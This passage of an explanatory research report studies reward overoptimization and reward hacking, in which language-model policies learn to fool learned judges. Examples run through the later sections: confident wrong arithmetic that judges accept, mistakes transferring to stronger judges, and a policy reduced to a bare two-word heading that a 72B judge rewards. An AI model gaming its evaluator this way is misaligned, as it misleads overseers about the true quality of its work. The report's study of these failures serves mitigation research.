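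The adversary could query KataGo's network about a possible reply before choosing a move, whereas a policy normally gets only a score for a finished answer. The adversary could also practise on a series of weaker versions, which a frozen judge doesn't have, although a graded score can play a similar role. These aids may have been essential for discovering the ring, but they weren't needed for using it. Pelrine used it without them, and the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without ever training against it. Some errors are also easy to find. One large judge, for example, accepted empty answers.

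A Go program also has many more chances to fail than a judge does. KataGo makes over a hundred moves in a game, a single blunder can lose it, and KataGo itself builds the ring of stones that is captured. The adversary can also set up the capture too far ahead for KataGo's search to find. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. A judge reads one finished answer and gives one verdict, with no future moves to foresee, so it should be harder to fool in this way than KataGo.

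However, part of KataGo's failure lay in how it evaluated a single position. With every stone visible, its network gave a winning chance above 99% to the side about to lose. This is the same kind of false positive that a judge makes. More computation did not reliably fix the error. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

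Some differences make robustness easier to achieve in Go than in judging text. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker in Go can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, and that the game is adversarial by nature, so KataGo trained entirely against an opponent trying to beat it. A judge trained on a fixed set of examples has not faced such an opponent in training, and it must handle any text the policy can write.

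The difference most favourable to judges is that a policy can also earn reward by giving right answers. The adversary's small network had no realistic prospect of outplaying KataGo, so it could win only by exploiting a mistake. If a policy can solve many of its problems, training can improve its answers without exploiting the judge's errors. The policy is in much the same position as the adversary only on problems it cannot solve.

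## How reward model size changes overoptimization

A policy that can earn reward both by improving its answers and by exploiting the judge's errors usually does some of each. Its true quality tends to rise at first and fall later. Gao and colleagues (2022) measured when the fall begins and how the timing depends on reward model size. Much of the later research on overoptimization starts from their formulas.

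### The 2022 experiment

All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The 6-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers to the same instruction, and each proxy learned to predict the gold model's preferences from 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The gold model is deliberately larger than every proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that a small network imitating a much larger one has a similar problem.

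A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimized each proxy through best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 60,000, and separately through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The proxies had from 1/400 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the policy, so any conclusion about much larger judges is an extrapolation.

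One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers and a description of a tornado highest of 100. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions do not follow a clean trend, however. The proxy's top answer of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. The gold model is also a learned judge and can make mistakes.

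### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the average gold reward, with the starting policy's average set to zero:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Both a and b are positive, and their values differ between the two formulas. Roughly, a describes how fast true quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement fades as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

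The researchers found both formulas by trying out curves rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the data for that method, so that data could not test it in the same way. This formula also cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

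The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero.

1. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d. It is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b).
2. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).
3. Putting that distance back into the reinforcement learning formula gives a gold reward of b·d at the peak.
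4. The reinforcement learning formula returns to zero when log d = a/b. That distance is e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak. Training has by then wiped out all its gains.

The table works this out for reinforcement learning with a = 1 and three invented values of b.

| b | Distance d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Distance d at which all gains are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | 55 |
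| 0.20 | 55 | 10.9 | 148 |
| 0.125 | 1,097 | 137 | 2,981 |

Cutting b by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, moves the peak from a distance of 20 to 55 and more than doubles its height. A policy trained on the better proxy therefore reaches its peak at the distance where a policy trained on the worse one has lost all its gains.

Without a penalty, KL distance grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Moving the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 therefore allows about 2.7 times as many steps before true quality starts to fall.

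With best-of-n sampling, the peak's position is less sensitive to b when measured in d, but very sensitive when measured in n. With a = 1 and b = 0.20, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If b falls by a fifth to 0.16, the peak moves only to d = 3.1, but reaching it takes about 47,000 answers.

### What a larger reward model buys

In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fit proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore had little effect on how fast true quality rose at first, but it delayed the decline and raised the peak. For best-of-n, both *a* and *b* changed smoothly with proxy size.

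Because the distance to the peak depends exponentially on a/b, a moderate decrease in b can push the peak beyond the end of any realistic run. In the last row of the table, halving b multiplies the distance by 55. Someone who trains for a fixed number of steps might never see the gold reward fall. But as long as b is positive, the formula still has a peak, and the gold reward falls without limit beyond it. So the formula is compatible with both the existence argument and the reachability argument.

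It would matter a great deal if b reached zero for a large enough reward model. In the measurements, b fell roughly logarithmically, dropping by a similar amount each time the reward model grew by the same factor. If that continued, b would eventually reach zero and then become negative, so the trend has to change somewhere. The data stop at 3 billion parameters, so they don't show whether b would level off before zero.

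A proxy that always agreed with the gold model would show no overoptimization, since the two rewards would be identical. The gold model's own mistakes would remain, such as its high score for the pothole answer. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

A reward model can improve with more data as well as more parameters. For a proxy with 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models that predict held-out comparisons equally well are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and they found weak evidence for this. If this is true, a judge's accuracy is what protects it, and adding parameters helps only to the extent that it improves accuracy.

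Larger reward models don't help on every task. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a policy with 9 billion parameters against reward models with 9 and 32 billion. With PPO and four answers per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. The larger model's advantage was consistent on mathematics, science and coding questions, but the smaller one gave clearly better results on AlignBench, a test of general answer quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in its preference labels.

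### A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner

In a smaller experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from training. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The results were similar with a reward model of 12 million parameters and with one of 3 billion.

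This result is hard to reconcile with a pure gap account, in which exploitation depends only on how far the judge exceeds the policy. On that account, a policy with five times as many parameters should reach the peak sooner and produce a larger difference between proxy and gold reward. The larger reward model had 2.5 times as many parameters as the small policy but only half as many as the large one, yet the peak hardly moved when the policy changed. The peak did move when the size of the reward model changed.

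The pattern fits better with what Wang calls the judge account, in which the judge's own quality determines how quickly overoptimization sets in. If this holds more widely, it is reassuring in one way, because a fixed judge would not lose its protective effect as policies get larger. But it also undermines the reason for wanting a judge stronger than the policy, because a good judge would delay the peak by the same distance for a weak policy as for a strong one, regardless of how the judge compared with the policy.

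Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. This kind of training can be viewed as starting from the policy's initial distribution of answers and shifting probability towards those with high scores. A larger policy may start with a more accurate model of how people write good answers without optimizing any harder against the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps, which implies it needed more steps to reach the peak.

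This result is tentative because it rests on two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues say a more careful study might find trends they missed. The comparison is also based on parameter count, and nobody measured how well the two policies could recognise their own bad answers or the judge's weak points.

Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may break down for policies that can work out how to mislead a reward model and then do so. They did not expect their own policies to be capable of this. Today's policies are far more capable than the GPT-3 series, so the warning matters more now than it did in 2022.

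With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and the larger ones did not get past this threshold much earlier. The paper mentions in a footnote that the threshold finding conflicts with other internal findings, but this casts no particular doubt on the policy-size result.

Hou and colleagues later confirmed on a larger scale one part of the finding, that larger policies benefit less. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. This could mean that the reward model was too weak to improve the larger policies much, or that they had less room to improve. Benchmark gains alone don't distinguish these explanations or show whether the larger policies exploited the reward model more.

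The evidence is mixed for judges that write their verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that larger policies peaked earlier under a fixed reasoning judge, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation grew at a similar rate for three policy sizes.

### Retraining the reward model along the way

Developers can pause a training run, collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps.

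1. Divide a total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k.
2. One round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward.
3. All k rounds together add d(a − b·log d + b·log k).
4. Compared with a single round over the same distance, the gain is b·d·log k.

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 5.0 to about 12. The gain comes entirely from resetting the b term. Retraining does not reduce errors that a already reflects, such as random noise in the scores.

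The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. It also cannot hold for very large k, because the formula is unreliable at short distances. Taken literally, it implies that retraining often enough would increase reward without limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote new answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared them, a new proxy trained on the comparisons, and the policy trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

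The best method kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL distance passed about 200. In later rounds, it stayed positive at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank, but the improvements became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

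These results cast doubt on both assumptions. If every round covers the same distance, the formula predicts equal gains from each round, because a and b don't change. In practice, the gains shrank even though the new reward models were better than the old ones, having been trained on more data.

Distances can add up across rounds only if each round starts from the policy the last one produced. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which left later rounds with few different answers to learn from. A better judge can therefore be introduced too late to help. It can stop rewarding a bad habit, but if the policy rarely writes anything else, the judge has few good answers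 to reward.

All of these proxies were smaller than the policy, so the experiment does not show how a much stronger judge would behave over several rounds.

### Overoptimization without a separate judge

Some training methods don't use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in pairs that people have already compared. During this training, the policy writes no new answers for a judge to score. The policy still defines an implicit reward, based on how much more probable an answer has become since training began.

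*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than one written by a person. As the models moved away from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold reward had in 2022.

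The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. However, a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so the results don't favour the logarithm over the simpler expression. The choice of formula matters for extrapolation because, with the same a and b, the logarithmic curve falls much more slowly at large distances. It therefore affects how much protection one expects from a small reduction in b.

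The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest did so less, and under one of the three methods it showed little or no overoptimization. Smaller models also relied more on the length of a summary, a simple feature that often goes with quality but is easy to overdo. Larger models did better here too, but the same network is both policy and implicit reward model, so nobody can use these results to separate the effect of a stronger judge from that of a stronger policy.

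Rafailov and colleagues show that true quality can fall without a policy discovering a judge's errors by trial and error. They trace the problem to the training comparisons, which cover only a tiny share of possible answers. Many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, and some give a high probability to answers that no comparison covers. A falling gold reward is therefore a sign of overoptimization, but more evidence is needed to show that the policy searched out and exploited particular errors.

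### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues (2022) found that more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the effect as neatly as the effect of reward model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a formula for the effect of comparisons in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They found that the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may move.

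The mathematical model treats training as a choice among many possible answers. Each answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons provide information about at most 2pM relevant answers on average.
2. For any other answer, the best available estimate of its reward is simply the average.
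3. The highest of m independent draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2·log m) above the average. No policy can therefore expect to gain more than σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), however well it uses the comparisons.
4. A separate argument shows that a policy which moves a KL distance of at most K cannot gain more than σ√(2K).

If every answer is relevant (p = 1) and there are 90,000 comparisons, as in 2022, the ceiling is 4.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 5.4σ. With 90,000 comparisons, optimizing beyond a KL distance of about 12 cannot raise the guaranteed limit, and it may lower the gold reward if the proxy's highest scores are wrong.

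Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, practically the same as log M at 99.0%. The square root of M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. With accurate labels, the two larger proxies gave statistically clearer support for the square root of log M.

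Gains that grow this slowly make collecting more labels a less promising way to prevent overoptimization. But the experiment varied the number of prompts along with the number of labels. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Hou and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training data, a reward model learned more from additional questions than from additional solutions to the same questions.

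Aouad and colleagues also did not train the policy, and training can make rare answers common. They only selected or reweighted answers from one fixed policy with 4 billion parameters, and they leave policy training to future work. Because they did not vary the policy's size, their results neither confirm nor refute the 2022 finding on policy size.

The ceiling does not depend on the size of the reward model. The proof covers every possible way of turning comparisons into scores, so a larger network trained on the same comparisons could not exceed the ceiling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* similarly argues that a judge's knowledge of what people want comes from a limited stock of human labels.

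But the proof relies on the assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any other answer, even one that differs by a single word. A capable judge is useful because it can generalize from one answer to another and because it knows a great deal before it sees any comparisons. For example, a language model that can do arithmetic can check the sum 5 + 8 + 28 without any preference labels. The ceiling does not apply to that kind of knowledge, and the advantage of a much stronger judge would have to come from it.

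## Judges up to sixteen times larger than the policy on school mathematics

School mathematics should suit a judge much stronger than its policy, because sums can be checked without preference labels. Wang tested judges with up to 16 times as many parameters as the policy, far beyond the range of the 2022 experiments.

Wang mainly wanted to know whether how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge depends on the capability gap between them (the gap account) or only on the judge's own quality (the judge account). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weaker judge and found that weakening the judge further made exploitation faster, which fits the gap account.

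### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Testing better judges on a single policy can't separate the accounts, because a better judge also widens the gap between judge and policy. Wang therefore crossed two policies with several judges. The policies were the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models. Both had first trained on 2,000 worked solutions, after which the 0.5B model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the 1.5B model solved 61%. The judges were general-purpose chat models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each of the 12 pairings had two to four runs.

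Because the reward was graded, Wang needed a cut-off to count false positives. For each pairing, he set it before training at the score that let through 80% of the policy's right answers. If F₀ is the false-positive rate before training and F is the rate at some later step, then

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge still accepts wrong answers at its initial rate and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the 7B Qwen judge at first accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and later 47%, a rise of 0.31 out of a possible 0.84, so the fooled fraction is 0.37. Onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches a chosen level, 0.3 or 0.5, in two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

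| Judge | Policy | Judge's parameters ÷ policy's | AUC before training | Onset at 0.3 (step) | Plateau | True accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
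| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 46.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
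| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |

The three largest judges all had about 15 to 16 times as many parameters as the 0.5B policy, yet their plateaus were 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). At the plateau, they accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers, respectively. A change in which problems the policy got wrong doesn't explain the rise. For the three Qwen2.5 judges, Wang found that the fooled fraction on 324 problems that both policies had failed in every sample before training was close to the fraction on all problems.

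Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. The differences are clear for Qwen, while the interval for the OLMo difference just touches zero. The Llama and OLMo judges of different sizes also come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

Judging accuracy explains part of the difference between families. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, where −1 would mean a higher AUC always came with a lower plateau. There are clear exceptions, such as the 3B Llama judge, which with the 0.5B policy had practically the same plateau as the 3B Qwen judge despite a much lower AUC. Wang also used AUC to predict the plateaus of three judges before looking at their results. The predicted order was correct, which would happen by chance one time in six.

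Both policies are Qwen models, and so is the judge with the lowest plateau, a 7B model. Other evidence suggests that sharing a family makes a judge worse at catching wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) compared 37 models and found that a model accepts wrong answers more readily when they resemble its own. The 7B Qwen judge may be better at school mathematics than the other judges, but Wang didn't record how many problems the largest judges could solve.

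AUC may also be a poor guide to the exploitability of judges trained specifically for judging. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied judges that check mathematical answers against a reference. Some judges fine-tuned for this task were more accurate than general-purpose models on fixed test data, but easier to exploit when used to train a policy.

### Did the gap or the judge set the pace?

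Before the runs, Wang chose two pairings to compare: the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge, and the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge. The pairing of smaller models has the larger parameter ratio, 6.3 against 4.9. It also has the larger gap on a measure that combines judging and solving skill, 2.40 against 1.49, calculated as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. On the gap account, exploitation should come no sooner in the smaller pairing than in the larger one. But the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after 26 steps in the smaller pairing, compared with 90 in the larger one, and the plateau was twice as high.

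The figure of 3.5 probably exaggerates the difference, because the 7B judge's plateau lies just below 0.5 and its runs cross that level late or not at all. At the 0.3 level, which Wang prefers for this reason, exploitation came 2.6 times sooner. In another comparison chosen in advance, the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge differed in the same direction.

Comparing the two policies under the same judge tests the gap account more directly. The account predicts that the larger policy will fool a given judge sooner, but with the 1.5B Qwen, 3B Qwen and 3B Llama judges, it reached the 0.3 level later. With the 7B Qwen judge it reached that level slightly sooner, but the difference was too small to mean much.

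One result did favour the gap account. In Wang's planned main analysis, which used the 0.5 level, the larger policy fooled the 7B judge about twice as fast. He set this result aside because the difference nearly vanished at 0.3, a planned secondary comparison, and because the plateaus were equal after he corrected for right answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. These are good reasons, but policy size could still matter more under a strong judge.

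The 12 pairings can't formally separate the two accounts. The plateau correlated more weakly with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, neither correlation clearly differs from zero. The gap and AUC are hard to tell apart because Wang's gap is the judge's AUC on another scale, minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies. Several pairings also share a judge or a policy, so these intervals are too narrow. The one judge smaller than its policy doesn't help much, since it solved problems about as well as the policy did.

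### True accuracy under the best judge

No pairing raised average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error, at any time. Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges and stayed flat for both policies under the 7B Qwen judge, even though that judge accepted more and more of their wrong answers.

Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward to check whether the judge had limited the policies' improvement, and tested the results on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so even a perfect reward produced no detectable improvement. Its lack of improvement under the 7B judge is therefore no evidence against that judge. The judge does seem to have prevented a modest gain in the 1.5B policy.

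These accuracies come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most probable next token. Training uses randomly sampled answers, and their accuracy did improve. With the 7B Qwen judge, the 0.5B policy's sampled accuracy rose from 23% to a peak of 47%, the same peak as under the true reward. Wang checked four pairings at step 50 and found that the rise came mostly from "sharpening", meaning that the policy's samples became more like its greedy answers, which were already more accurate. Someone who uses sampled answers would still benefit. In 11 of the 12 pairings, sampled accuracy rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in the 2022 experiments.

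The 7B Qwen judge was unexploitable for 150 steps in the loosest sense, meaning that the policy suffered no serious loss of true quality. It failed the stricter test that the policy must not learn to exploit errors at all. The 7B OLMo judge had almost the same advantage in parameters but failed both tests, since the 0.5B policy's accuracy under it fell from 33% to 21%.

The setup made exploitation easier in some ways. The judges gave one-word verdicts, which left no room for reasoning, and training had no KL penalty, which would probably have slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. Wang used only one task, one prompt and one learning rate, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. In longer runs, the 7B Qwen judge might have done worse, or the 0.5B policy might have done better under the true reward.

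### Ordinary mistakes that judges accept

The answer that gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 is typical of what the policies learned to write. The 1.5B policy produced it at training step 57 of a run against the 7B Qwen judge. The answer explains each step of its solution in a full sentence.

In a sample of 220 answers that the scoring program marked wrong but the judges accepted, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Most of the rest were either right answers that the program had misread or cases where the reference answer was disputable. Wang found no strange strings of characters or other tricks. Accepted wrong answers were no longer than rejected ones, and in most pairings they were shorter.

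On another problem, the policy needed little searching to find a wrong answer that the judge accepted. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. The right answer for Sun City is 12,000. Before training, the 0.5B policy answered 7,000 in one sample and 14,500 in another. The 3B Qwen judge scored these 0.15 and 0.32, so it accepted 14,500 at a cut-off of 0.24. At step 22 of training, the policy wrote that 3 × 2000 − 500 = 550 and concluded that Sun City has 1,550 people, and the judge scored this answer 0.68.

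The 7B judge's remaining errors were on mistakes the policy commonly made, contrary to the reachability argument. The judge caught more of these mistakes than the smaller judges did, but it still accepted enough of them for training to reinforce them.

The policies also learned something more general than wrong answers to particular problems. Under the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the 0.5B policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell. Factual questions can work differently. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer such questions or say "I don't know". A judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. A wrong fact doesn't help with a different question, but a convincing way of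 presenting a bad calculation may work on many problems. Consistent with this, Yue and Vance found that a judge's preference for longer answers carried over to new questions.

### Scoring plausibility instead of correctness

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such errors arise because a judge that sees an answer but no reference can assess only how plausible the answer looks. Training then selects for plausible mistakes.

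In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge, so there was no capability gap. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without a reference. Direct preference optimization then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy answer in a short fixed format without extended reasoning.

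On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow. The rise in acceptance therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method itself.

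The judge can overstate the policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training the judge overstated it by only 9 points. But the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The overstatement was small mainly because the policy made few mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge would grade answers to harder problems.

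Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama 8B and Gemma 12B, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The 14B judge has 3.5 times as many parameters as the policy, and its false-positive rate rose by 20 points even though the policy had never received a score from it. A policy can learn to fool a stronger judge by training against a weaker one. Wang found less transfer when he gave a 3B Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges. Answers from runs against the 1.5B judge hardly fooled it, and those from runs against the 3B and 7B judges fooled it only partly.

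Requiring several judges to agree had limited benefit because judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three families accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41% to 73%. Yue and Vance found a similar overlap in wrongly rejected answers. At least two of three judges from other labs also rejected 76% to 88% of the right answers that one judge rejected.

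Exploitation did not always occur, however. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12B Gemma model, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs but did not rise in two others.

### Having the judge solve the problem first

Zhou's 4B judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the policy got right in its restricted format. That ability was enough to reject most wrong answers, but the judge didn't use it. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it had a false-positive rate of 72%. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

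A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can be no higher than its own error rate on those problems, here about 7%. Zhou also used a version of this judge as the reward, with the policy's answer hidden while the judge solved the problem. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

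Some of the benefit of solving the problem first may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that did this could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256. Either way, the result qualifies Wang's findings, because his judges answered in one word and had no chance to use their skill at solving problems.

Having the judge solve the problem first requires a judge that is good at the task itself. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge pick the best of 16 programs written by a 1.7B model. With an 8B judge, the acceptance rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 38 points, and solving first cut this gap to 23. With the 1.7B model as its own judge, solving first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

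Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much more capable judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs over 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round seeded the next. Half the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged intervals with a gap between them, and the judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge solved the task first, its solution was correct and no bad program scored highly.

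On a task about reading time durations, having the judge solve the problem first made its grading worse. The judge's own program accepted badly formed input, and the number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of these runs, the programs got exactly the same hidden-test score as the judge's own solution.

A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did better on the interval task without solving it first, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. When the models were asked to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. Gozel tested only four small tasks, ran Haiku once on this one, and is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Even so, the result shows that a model's general ranking can be a misleading guide to how well it judges a particular task. A few attempts at the task, scored against hidden tests, better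 predicted how well each model judged and cost only pennies.

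## A 72-billion-parameter judge that rewarded empty answers

A judge that can see the right answer has an easier job than the judges in Wang's and Zhou's main experiments, because it only has to decide whether the policy's final answer matches the reference. In 2025, the researchers who later released *Master RM*, a judge designed to resist exploitation, trained a policy using a much larger judge that could see the reference answers. The policy stopped answering the questions, and the judge kept accepting its responses.

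### How the run collapsed

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters.

1. The training set held 30,000 questions with reference answers. The policy wrote four answers to each question and could use up to 1,024 tokens per answer.
2. The judge compared each answer with the reference, and its verdict set the reward.
3. The researchers updated the policy with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO and GRPO, and used a small KL penalty.
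4. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.
5. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote the same two-word heading, which announces a thought process, and nothing else. A dozen similar announcements made up almost all the rest.
6. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, although they contained no answer.

Ordinary solutions often begin with a phrase of this kind, so the policy had only to stop after its first line.

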